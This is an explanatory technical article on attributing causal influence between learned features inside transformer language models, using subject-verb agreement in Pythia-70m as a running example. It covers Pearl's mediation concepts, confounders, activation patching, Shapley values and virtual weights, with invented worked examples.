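# Attributing influence between internal features of neural networks across layers and tokens

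## What internal features are and how one can influence another

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Between input and output, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what these activations represent and how some of them produce others. Much recent work in the field treats *features* as the basic parts. A feature is a direction in the activations, or a learned unit, that researchers treat as one variable, usually because it responds to a pattern a person can recognise, such as plural nouns.

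Researchers then make claims about pairs of features, and one pair will serve as the example throughout. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) studies how Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers, makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The dogs that the woman sees", the next verb should be "are" or "do" rather than "is" or "does", because its subject is "dogs". A feature in the first layer responds to plural nouns, including "dogs". Four words later, on "sees", a feature in the last layer helps select a plural verb. The claim is that the plural-noun feature (the source) drives the plural-verb feature (the target). Solinsky and Pakhomov tested this by changing the source and recording the target.

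Links between features show which active features contributed to a model's answer. A list of active features can't explain the answer by itself, because many of them may have had nothing to do with it. The links are also useful to auditors because, as Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the internal computation may contain reasoning steps that never appear in the model's written output. Anyone who edits a model by turning a feature up or down also needs to know what else will change.

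### The transformer as a grid

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers, 512 of them in Pythia-70m) for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. One can picture this as a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top.

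The vector that runs up the column above one token is that token's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing itself, and each layer reads from it with a linear map and adds its result back in. For token position $t$ and layer $\ell$,

$$x_t^{\ell+1} = x_t^{\ell} + a_t^{\ell} + m_t^{\ell},$$

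where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention part and $m$ the output of its MLP part. At any height, then, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers below have added. Whatever the first layer wrote on "dogs" is still there at the last layer, unless something in between wrote its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that.

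The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one token position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Only attention moves information between positions, and in these models each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so "dogs" can affect "sees" but not the reverse.

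An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. The output of one head at position $t$ is

$$\sum_{s \le t} A_{t,s}\, W_O W_V\, x_s .$$

The number $A_{t,s}$ is the share of its attention that the head at position $t$ gives to position $s$, and these shares together form the attention pattern. The matrix product $W_O W_V$ determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Elhage and colleagues stress that the pattern and the copying are separable. The information that a head at "sees" copies from "dogs" may be unrelated to why it attends there. The pattern comes from a different pair of matrices, which produce a query vector at $t$ and a key vector at $s$. The dot product of these vectors is a score, and a softmax turns the scores into shares that sum to one, so more attention to "dogs" means less to some other token.

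Before an attention or MLP part reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into logits, the scores that the model converts into next-token probabilities.

### From neurons to features

Individual neurons are difficult units to study because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so has to spread each concept over many of them. If the "plural" signal is spread across hundreds of neurons that also carry other signals, studying one of those neurons reveals little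 about how the model represents plurals.

Researchers therefore train a second, smaller network to rewrite the activations in terms of better units. In early work of this kind, described in Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. Three types of such networks matter here, and one pair of formulas covers them all:

$$z^{\ell} = \sigma\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell} + b_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell} z^{k} + b_{\text{dec}}^{\ell}.$$

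The left-hand formula, the encoder, turns an input vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$ of feature activations. The function $\sigma$ and the training objective together keep nearly all of these activations at zero. The right-hand formula, the decoder, builds an output $\hat{y}$ from the few active features. The types differ in their input, their target output, and the layers $k$ that the sum runs over.

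| Type | Input $x$ | What $\hat{y}$ should match | Layers in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) | activations at one place in the model | those same activations | the same layer |
| Transcoder | what an MLP reads | what that MLP outputs | the same layer |
| Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | the residual stream at the feature's layer | the MLP output at layer $\ell$ | layer $\ell$ and all earlier ones |

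Every feature has an encoder vector, one row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which sets how strongly the feature activates on a given input. It also has a decoder vector, one column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which the feature adds to the output when it is active. A CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

Claims about influence depend on whether the features come from an SAE or a transcoder. An SAE describes the activations at one point and leaves the MLPs between two points unchanged. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that the measured effect of one SAE feature on another through an MLP therefore holds only for the input on which it was measured. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so its features connect to one another directly. Its features were about as interpretable as an SAE's in a blind rating of 50 features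 from each, in which Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features interpretable.

CLTs also merge repeated features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found that ordinary transcoders gave a path of length seven consisting entirely of Copenhagen features, while a CLT collapsed the path into layer 1 features. The number of steps between a source and a target therefore depends partly on the dictionary. The shorter path is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues concede that the original model may really contain the longer chain.

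None of these dictionaries is exact. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. When the CLT replaced the MLPs, the model's top next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. Cost is less of a barrier to such work than it used to be. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports training a CLT with 65,536 features per layer on a model of about a billion parameters in 17 hours on one eight-GPU machine.

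It is not settled whether features need to replace neurons as the units of analysis. Arora and colleagues looked for small sets of units that would reproduce subject-verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, and about 200 MLP neurons did so almost perfectly, on a par with SAE features. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the MLP's output, after the projection back down, where the sets were about 100 times larger. Ameisen and colleagues, however, found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on every measure they used, including how easily a language model could interpret the units. I think these results are compatible only because they measure different things, since a few neurons can control a behaviour even when each of them is hard to label.

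### What "feature 47 at layer 3 on token 5" means

The phrase "layer 3, feature 47, token 5" names a feature node. "Layer 3" identifies the dictionary whose encoder reads at layer 3, "feature 47" is an arbitrarily numbered entry in that dictionary, and "token 5" is a position in one particular input. The node has a single value on that input, usually zero. The same feature on token 6 is a different node.

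Solinsky and Pakhomov write such addresses compactly and count from zero. Their source is 0:mlp:134@1, feature 134 of the first layer's MLP output on the second token, "dogs". Their target is 5:attn:966@5, a feature of the last layer's attention output on "sees". In Pythia-70m, the first MLP receives the token vectors before any attention has taken effect, so the source feature's value on "dogs" depends only on that token.

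Researchers usually choose a label such as "plural noun" by reading the texts on which a feature is most active, and they can get it wrong. The link between two nodes can be real even if their labels are inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues at first took one arithmetic feature to mean "the sum ends in 5", but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

### Routes from a source to a target

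Within a single run of the model, a feature can influence only features in later layers, at the same token or later ones. It can do so in several ways.

1. *The residual stream at the same token.* An active source adds its decoder vector $d_s$, scaled by its activation $z_s$, to the stream. A later transcoder feature on the same token picks this up through its encoder vector $e_t$, and the contribution is $z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$. The plural-noun feature can affect later features on "dogs" in this way. It cannot reach "sees", which has a stream of its own.

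2. *MLPs.* What the source writes also enters the MLPs above it, and these compute new features that may go on to affect the target. Such go-betweens are mediators. A plural-noun feature might feed a "plural subject" feature in a middle layer, and that feature might do the rest.

3. *Values copied by attention.* A head at "sees" that attends to "dogs" copies part of what it finds there, including the source's contribution. For one head the amount is $z_s\,A_{t,s}\,(e_t^{\top} W_O W_V\, d_s)$: the source's activation, times the share of attention, times a fixed number that depends only on the weights. The copying can also take several hops, and Solinsky and Pakhomov found one path that stops at the token right after the noun.

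4. *Changes to attention patterns and normalisation.* The source can also alter where a head attends. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one on each side, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, show. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, likewise trace high scores to features in queries and keys that line up in a few shared directions. If being plural makes "dogs" a better match for the query at "sees", the head will copy more of everything on "dogs", its plural marking and the rest alike. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this kind of influence in a prompt where the model had to abbreviate "National Digital Analytics Group". The word "National" had almost no measured effect on the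 answer, but their method left changes in attention out of account.

Normalisation has a more diffuse effect. When a feature makes the stream's vector longer, the normalisation step divides by a larger number, which slightly weakens every other feature on that token. Solinsky and Pakhomov ignore this because they think it doesn't strongly affect which features a vector carries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that ignoring it is one reason their predictions get the size of effects wrong even where the direction is roughly right.

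5. *Generated text that the model reads back in.* Once the model has produced "are", that word becomes an input token like any other. Solinsky and Pakhomov note that the architecture makes no robust distinction between the model's own words and the user's. Through this route a feature in the last layer can influence one in the first layer, on the next token, which is impossible within a single run. The influence passes through the choice of a word. A small change in the source may therefore have no effect at all, or it may tip "is" into "are" and change everything that follows.

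Because there are several routes, equally careful researchers can assign different influence values to the same pair of features, depending on which routes they include. In an invented example, the plural-noun feature has activation 4 on "dogs", and one head at "sees" gives "dogs" half of its attention. With full attention on "dogs", each unit of the plural-noun feature would add 1.5 to the input of the plural-verb feature, and everything else on "dogs" would add 2 in total. The other tokens add nothing, so the input is 0.5 × (4 × 1.5 + 2) = 4. Setting the plural-noun feature to zero lowers this input by 0.5 × 4 × 1.5 = 3 if the attention pattern is frozen at its original values. If the pattern can change, and attention to "dogs" drops to 0.2, the input falls to 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, a change of 3.6. Mediators on other tokens could raise or lower that figure.

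A statistical measure might be near zero for the same pair. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a second plural-noun feature, 0:mlp:829, whose links to later features were almost identical to those of the first. If the two features nearly always rise and fall together, someone who knows the second feature's value learns almost nothing more about the target from the first, even though switching the first off would still move the target by 3 or 3.6. Each figure is correct for its own conditioning set, which is whatever the researcher held fixed or controlled for.

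## Stating the claim and choosing what to hold fixed

"The plural-noun feature drives the plural-verb feature" could mean any of the following.

- *Association.* Across many prompts, the plural-verb feature tends to be more active when the plural-noun feature is more active.
- *Prediction given a conditioning set.* Someone who already knows the values of certain other variables predicts the plural-verb feature better after learning the value of the plural-noun feature. This is predictive attribution. Granger causality, a standard test for time series, formalises one version of it.
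- *Total effect.* If a researcher changes the plural-noun feature and lets everything downstream respond, the plural-verb feature changes.
- *Direct effect.* If a researcher changes the plural-noun feature but holds the mediators fixed, the plural-verb feature still changes.

Total and direct effects are both forms of causal attribution, and either can describe a single prompt or an average over many. Measuring an association between two features takes many prompts, because one run of the model gives only one pair of values.

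Evidence for one of these claims often gives little support to another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts them using Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Its rungs are association, intervention, and counterfactuals about a particular case, and evidence from a lower rung doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. The paper examines 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and finds that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. In a typical example, researchers train a simple classifier to predict some property from activations and then write that the model "encodes" the property. That proportion of claims is uncertain, since seven language models that repeated the annotation flagged between 34% and 66% of them.

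### Effects in Pearl's notation

Let $S$ be the activation of the source, $T$ that of the target and $M$ that of a mediator. The expression $\mathbb{E}[T \mid S=s]$ is the average of $T$ over the prompts on which $S$ happens to equal $s$. Pearl writes $\mathbb{E}[T \mid do(S=s)]$ for the average over all prompts when someone sets $S$ to $s$, whatever value it would otherwise have had. The total effect of moving the source from a reference value $s^*$ to $s$ is

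$$TE = \mathbb{E}[T \mid do(S=s)] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid do(S=s^*)].$$

A direct effect also requires a value at which to hold the mediator. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a paper first published in 2001, distinguishes two choices. The *controlled* direct effect holds the mediator at a value $m$ that the researcher picks:

$$CDE(m) = \mathbb{E}[T \mid do(S=s, M=m)] - \mathbb{E}[T \mid do(S=s^*, M=m)].$$

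The *natural* direct effect leaves the mediator, case by case, at whatever value it takes when the source is at its reference value. Write $M_{s^*}$ for that value and $T_{s,\,M_{s^*}}$ for the target when the source is at $s$ and the mediator stays at $M_{s^*}$. Then

$$NDE = \mathbb{E}[T_{s,\,M_{s^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[T_{s^*}], \qquad NIE = \mathbb{E}[T_{s^*,\,M_s}] - \mathbb{E}[T_{s^*}].$$

The natural *indirect* effect, on the right, holds the source at its reference value and changes only the mediator, setting it to the value it would have taken had the source changed.

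Pearl's example shows how much these effects can differ. A patient takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and the drug works only when the patient has taken aspirin. The total effect of the drug is recovery. The natural direct effect is zero, because an untreated patient takes no aspirin and the drug fails without it. The natural indirect effect is also zero, because aspirin alone does nothing. The controlled direct effect is recovery if the researcher fixes aspirin at "taken" and zero if it is fixed at "not taken". In a linear system, the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect and the controlled direct effect is the same for every $m$, but neither is true in general.

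Researchers studying features sometimes freeze the mediators at their values on the original prompt, which gives the natural direct effect for that prompt. They also sometimes set all the mediators to zero, which gives the controlled direct effect at $m=0$.

Mediation vocabulary varies between papers. Most interpretability papers that use it, including *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), treat the prompt as the thing changed, a component inside the model as the mediator, and the model's answer as the outcome. For a claim about two features, the source feature is the thing changed and the target feature is the outcome. Some authors say "pure" where Pearl says "natural". Robins and Greenland introduced the original name, "pure direct effect", in 1992, according to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015).

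### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Whether a researcher should hold a third variable fixed depends on where it sits in relation to the source and target.

A *confounder* is a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. For example, the word "dogs" activates a plural-noun feature, but it also activates other features that encode plurality, and these may raise a plural-verb feature on their own. The plural-noun and plural-verb features would then rise and fall together even if neither affected the other. Anyone estimating a causal effect from passively recorded activations has to condition on confounders.

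A *mediator*, such as the "plural subject" feature, carries influence from one feature to another. Holding it fixed blocks the influence that passes through it, which is correct when measuring a direct effect but not a total effect.

A *collider* is a variable that two others both affect. Suppose two unrelated features both raise the score of "are", and a researcher keeps only the prompts on which the model answered "are". In these prompts, when one feature is weak the other is usually strong, because otherwise the model would probably have given a different answer. The selection has created a negative correlation between the features. Analysing only the prompts that a model gets right can have the same effect.

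*Algorithms of causal inference for the analysis of effective connectivity* (Chicharro and Panzeri, 2014) gives a general rule that also covers larger graphs. A path between two variables carries no association if it contains a non-collider in the conditioning set, or a collider that is outside the set and affects nothing in it. If every path between the two variables meets one of these conditions, they are independent given that set.

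### A worked example

The following invented system has one confounder $C$, a source $S$, a mediator $M$ and a target $T$. The variables $C$, $E$ and $N$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1.

$$S = C + E, \qquad M = 0.5S + N, \qquad T = -0.2S + 0.6M + C.$$

$E$ is the part of the source $S$ that is unrelated to the confounder, and $N$ is the part of the mediator that doesn't come from the source. The source lowers the target $T$ directly and raises it through the mediator, and the confounder affects both source and target. A researcher records these variables on many prompts and fits a linear regression of $T$ on $S$.

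**With nothing conditioned on, the slope is 0.6.** The slope is the covariance of $S$ and $T$ divided by the variance of $S$. The variance of $S$ is $1+1=2$. Its covariance with $M$ is $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, and with $C$ it is 1. So

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S,T)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = \frac{-0.2 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 1 + 1}{2} = \frac{1.2}{2} = 0.6.$$

**Given $M$, the slope is 0.3.** The equation for $T$ contains $C$, which the regression omits, so its coefficients reflect the best estimate of $C$ from $S$ and $M$. That estimate is $0.5S$, because half the variance of $S$ comes from $C$, and $M$ adds nothing because it is $0.5S$ plus unrelated noise. Substituting $0.5S$ for $C$ gives $-0.2S + 0.6M + 0.5S = 0.3S + 0.6M$.

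**Given $C$, the slope is 0.1.** Substituting the equation for $M$ into the equation for $T$ gives

$$T = -0.2S + 0.6(0.5S + N) + C = 0.1S + 0.6N + C.$$

When the regression includes $C$, it omits only $N$, which is unrelated to $S$, so the slope is 0.1. This is also the total effect, because setting $S$ directly and letting $M$ respond changes $T$ by 0.1 per unit of $S$.

**The slope given both $C$ and $M$ is −0.2.** The regression now includes every variable in the equation for $T$, so it recovers the equation's coefficients exactly, and the slope is the direct effect. The indirect effect through $M$ is $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, so the total effect is $-0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1$.

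| Conditioning set | Slope of $T$ on $S$ | Question it answers | Share of the remaining variance of $T$ that $S$ explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.6 | How much higher is $T$, on average, on prompts where $S$ is one unit higher? | 46% |
| $M$ | 0.3 | How much does one unit of $S$ shift the prediction of $T$ for someone who already knows $M$? | 19% |
| $C$ | 0.1 | How much does $T$ change if someone raises $S$ by one unit and everything downstream responds? | 3% |
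| $C$ and $M$ | −0.2 | How much does $T$ change if someone raises $S$ by one unit and holds $M$ fixed? | 100% |

Leaving out the confounder adds 0.5 to the slope, which turns 0.1 into 0.6 and −0.2 into 0.3. The slope of 0.3 is fine for prediction, but as an estimate of the direct effect it has the wrong sign, even though the researcher controlled for the mediator.

The last column measures predictive attribution, which doesn't follow the size of the causal effects either. The total variance of $T$ is 1.58, of which only 0.032 remains once $C$ and $M$ are known, and $S$ accounts for all of that. A source can therefore explain all the remaining variance and still have a small causal effect.

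Verifying that one feature affects a second, and that the second affects a third, does not establish that the first affects the third. In the example, a direct effect of −0.3 would exactly cancel the 0.3 that comes through the mediator, leaving no total effect. Raising $S$ would still raise $M$, and raising $M$ would still raise $T$, but raising $S$ would not change $T$. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of a hiker who ducks because a boulder is rolling towards them, and survives because they duck. The boulder didn't cause the hiker to survive, because without it the hiker would have survived anyway.

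Methods that infer links from statistical independence usually assume that such exact cancellations don't occur, an assumption known as faithfulness. This assumption seems less safe in a trained network than elsewhere, because Elhage and colleagues saw signs that some components write the negative of what others wrote.

### What is special about neural networks

In most sciences, the direction of causation is in doubt. Chicharro and Panzeri, who write about brain recordings, point out that $S \to M \to T$, $S \leftarrow M \leftarrow T$ and $S \leftarrow M \to T$ all produce the same pattern of independence, so passive recording cannot tell them apart. A transformer's architecture fixes the direction, because influence within one run never goes back to an earlier layer or token.

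Researchers can also set any internal variable to any value and rerun the same prompt. Pearl notes that measuring a natural direct effect in medicine would require testing the same patients with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. In a network, the measurement takes two or three extra runs. In the worked example, setting $S$ by hand breaks its connection to $C$, so researchers obtain the total effect of 0.1 without measuring $C$. If they also set $M$, they obtain −0.2.

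Setting $M$ is safer than recording it and conditioning on it afterwards. If a hidden variable affects both $M$ and $T$, then $M$ is a collider between the source $S$ and that variable, and conditioning on $M$ makes them statistically dependent even when the researcher has randomised $S$.

The prompt is a root variable, meaning that nothing inside the model causes it, so no variable in the model can confound its effects. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that, for language models, observed and counterfactual distributions take the same form when one conditions only on the prompt. The effects of internal features can be confounded, because earlier parts of the model produce those features.

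Researchers disagree about how much this control can establish. Mueller thinks counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks because researchers have full access to every node and connection. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Rerunning the model with a particular number changed shows what would have happened on this prompt, but not whether that number represents plurality. Much of the doubt that Joshi and colleagues raise is about this second question.

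#### Determinism and screening off

The forward pass that turns a prompt into next-token scores is deterministic, and this makes some conditioning sets useless. Let $h$ be the full state of the network at a layer between source and target, meaning the residual streams of all tokens up to and including the target's. Everything above that layer is a function of $h$, so $T = f(h)$, and

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid h, S] = \mathbb{E}[T \mid h].$$

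Once $h$ is known, also learning $S$ does not help predict the target. Statisticians say $h$ *screens off* the source from the target. It does the same for every feature below that layer. A test of predictive attribution that conditions on $h$ will therefore return zero for the plural-noun feature even if switching that feature off would turn "are" into "is".

The state has to cover all the relevant tokens. The residual stream on "sees" halfway up the network doesn't screen off the plural-noun feature on "dogs", because attention heads in later layers can still copy information from "dogs". If a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs, the state also has to include the activations of earlier features, since these features write directly to later layers.

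Interventions have the same problem. If a researcher holds the whole state $h$ fixed and changes $S$, nothing above that layer can change, because everything in a transformer travels through the residual stream. A direct effect therefore makes sense only relative to a list of mediators to hold fixed, and that list must exclude the stream itself so that it can carry the source's contribution. Researchers usually freeze later features, and often attention patterns as well, and count the remaining effect as direct.

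Mueller suggests that an entire residual vector might act as this kind of bottleneck, but sees no reason to expect the same of single neurons, heads or SAE features. Conditioning on a few mediator features therefore blocks only some routes.

Conditioning on the input causes a different failure. The source is a fixed function of the prompt, so it has the same value in every run on that prompt, and the slope is zero divided by zero. In the worked example, conditioning on both $C$ and $E$ would do this, since they determine $S$. The estimate of 0.1 was possible only because $E$ still varied after the researcher accounted for $C$. The plural-noun feature in Pythia-70m is an extreme case because the noun alone fixes its value. The noun is also the obvious confounder, but conditioning on it leaves no variation in the feature, so only an intervention can change the feature while the noun stays the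 same.

#### Hidden confounders

Between these extremes, researchers normally condition on other features from the dictionary, but dictionaries are incomplete. If $C$ is in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, a researcher working from recorded activations can obtain 0.6 or 0.3 but never 0.1 or −0.2. Using more prompts makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Intervening on $S$ avoids the problem, provided the edit changes only $S$.

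### When the effect depends on another feature

In the worked example, one unit of $S$ has the same effect whatever the values of the other variables. Networks contain nonlinear steps, so the effect of a feature often depends on those values.

Suppose two features $A$ and $B$ are each either off (0) or on (1). If the target activates only when both are on, it behaves as an AND gate. A unit that computes $\max(0, A+B-1)$ does this, and a transcoder feature with a negative bias has that form. If either feature alone is enough to activate the target, the target behaves as an OR gate.

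| State of $B$ | Effect of $A$ on an AND target | Effect of $A$ on an OR target |
|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | 0 |
| off | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who starts with both features on and switches $A$ off will conclude that $A$ matters only in the AND gate. A researcher who starts with both off and switches $A$ on will conclude that it matters only in the OR gate. Pearl's patient example has the structure of an AND gate, with the drug and the aspirin as the two inputs.

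*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two forms of the most common kind of experiment. Activation patching overwrites an activation in one run of the model with its value from a run on another prompt. One prompt is "clean" and produces the behaviour of interest, while the other is "corrupted" and doesn't. *Noising* puts corrupted values into the clean run, and *denoising* puts clean values into the corrupted run. Noising one component at a time finds both inputs of an AND gate but misses both inputs of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse.

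Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this to tell the gates apart in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They search for important connections twice, once by noising and once by denoising. Connections that appear only under noising count as AND, those that appear only under denoising count as OR, and those that appear under both count as ADDER, meaning that the inputs sum. They checked the labels in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019, by removing one or two connections into the same component. In AND gates, removing two did about as much damage as removing one. In OR gates, removing one did little, and in ADDER gates, removing a second made the damage much larger. OR gates mostly joined components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. The two searches need to keep about the same number of connections, or some ADDER connections get the wrong label.

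The differences can be large. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". When they patched one attention head that copies the right name to the end into the corrupted run, the score of the right name over the wrong one rose by 2.58. Patching the same head out of the clean run lowered that score by only 0.29. Ablating the 118 heads outside the known 26-head circuit lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also ablated. A claim that those 118 heads help or hurt therefore has to specify the state of the circuit.

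Noising and denoising differ less for subject-verb agreement. The clean and corrupted prompts differ in one word, and the two methods ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.996, against 0.51 for the name task with three new names in the corrupted prompt). Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the gap between the two directions shrinks as the two prompts produce more similar activations, and disappears where the downstream computation is linear. A claim about plural nouns and verbs is therefore less likely than most to depend on the direction, at least when the experiment swaps "dogs" for "dog". Setting a feature to zero or to ten times its normal value is a bigger change, and these results don't show that the gap would be small there.

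Perfect OR gates may also be uncommon. As of 2024, Mueller found no demonstrated case of components in a large language model that were fully redundant while all of them were active, and he expects most parallel causes to have additive effects instead. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backup components compensated for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed, which makes the measured effect much smaller but still detectable.

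Averaging over prompts can hide these differences. If $B$ is on in half the prompts, the average effect of $A$ on either gate is 0.5, a value that occurs on no prompt. If a source raises the target by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average effect is zero. The average is the right number for planning an edit to the feature across all those prompts, but it doesn't explain any one answer.

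### Averaging over orders

If the effect of $A$ depends on whether $B$ is already on, one response is to average over both possibilities. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, do this for any number of inputs. Imagine switching the features on one at a time, in every possible order, and recording how much the target changes when it is the turn of feature $i$. The average of these changes is its Shapley value. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, give the formula

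$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{R \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{v(R \cup \{i\}) - v(R)}{\binom{n-1}{|R|}},$$

where $P$ is the set of $n$ features and $v(R)$ is the value of the target when only the features in $R$ are on. The values always add up to the difference between everything on and everything off.

For the AND gate, $A$ contributes 0 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.5. For the OR gate it contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its value is again 0.5. The averaging has divided the credit fairly and thrown away the difference between the two gates. An interaction term preserves it:

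$$v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{A\}) - v(\{B\}) + v(\emptyset).$$

The interaction term is +1 for AND and −1 for OR. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, also keep a separate interaction term when they divide a total effect among several mediators. They train their networks so that the separate contributions add up as closely as possible to the total effect.

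The other difficulty is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs the value of the target for every subset of the $n$ features, or $2^n$ values. Twenty features require about a million runs of the model. The 88 features active on an average token in the transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues would require about $3 \times 10^{26}$. Researchers therefore sample subsets, running one forward pass for each, and *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) reports that an accurate estimate can take thousands of passes for a single input. Another option is to keep the number of players small. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides the importance of an attention head among only its query, key and value inputs, so it needs only eight combinations.

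Shapley averaging also requires a choice about what "off" means. Sun and colleagues distinguish methods that fill in a missing variable with typical values, regardless of the remaining variables, from methods that fill it in with its expected value given those variables. In the worked example, let $S = 1$ and let $C$ and $M$ be "off". Filling in their expected values given $S$ yields $C = 0.5$ and $M = 0.5$, so $T$ is 0.6, the purely associational figure, which credits the source with the confounder's effect. Intervening to set $S$ to 1, while leaving $C$ at its average of 0 and letting $M$ respond, yields $T = 0.1$.

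### A template for a complete claim

Joshi and colleagues end their paper with a checklist that asks authors to name the quantity they measured, the kind of evidence they have, the alternatives they haven't ruled out and the range of inputs their claim applies to. For a link between two features, most of that fits into one sentence. A causal claim has this form:

> On [prompts], changing [source node] from [value] to [value], with [variables] held at [values] and [other variables] allowed to change in response, changes [target node] by [amount]. This result does not rule out [alternatives].

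A predictive claim has this form:

> Across [prompts], once [conditioning set] is known, also knowing the value of [source node] reduces the error in predicting [target node] by [amount]. This does not rule out [alternatives].

Here is the causal template filled in with the invented figures for "The dogs that the woman sees": "On this prompt, changing the plural-noun feature on 'dogs' from 4 to 0 lowers the input to the plural-verb feature on 'sees' by 3, with the attention pattern and all other features on 'dogs' held at their original values. We don't know whether the same holds for other nouns, or when the attention pattern can change in response."

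## Finding candidate links from weights and co-activation

To fill in such a template, researchers first need a source and a target worth testing. The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion pairs. Researchers can narrow these down with little compute by reading links off the weights, or by counting how often features are active together over a large body of text. These methods hold little or nothing fixed, so they can only propose links.

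### Virtual weights

For two features on the same token, the source's direct contribution to the target's input is its activation times a fixed number, the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. Researchers call this number the pair's *virtual weight*:

$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t.$$

For a cross-layer transcoder feature, $d_s$ is the sum of the decoder vectors that it writes before the target's layer.

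Suppose a residual stream has three dimensions and a "plural subject" feature has the encoder vector (1, 0.5, −1). The table lists four invented features from earlier layers.

| Source | Decoder vector | Virtual weight | Source's average activation when the target is active | Virtual weight × average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plural noun | (0.8, 0.4, 0) | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hebrew text | (0.5, 0.2, −0.6) | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
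| Object of a verb | (−0.9, −0.2, 0.5) | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Any noun | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 |

The plural-noun feature's virtual weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0 × (−1) = 1, so an activation of 4 adds 4 to the target's input. Apart from the effects of normalisation, this holds on every prompt, because the formula contains only weights.

The virtual weight leaves out mediators and attention, so it reveals nothing about how "dogs" influences "sees".

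#### Interference

The Hebrew-text feature has a larger virtual weight than the plural-noun feature, but it is never active on the same token as the target. Forcing it on would raise the target's input, but the link has no effect on ordinary text. Researchers call such useless or harmful links *interference*, which results from superposition. A model with more features than dimensions cannot make all their vectors perpendicular, so some unrelated features have nonzero dot products.

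In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reproduced the problem in very small networks. They trained one network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, then trained it again from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interfering weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and interfering weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

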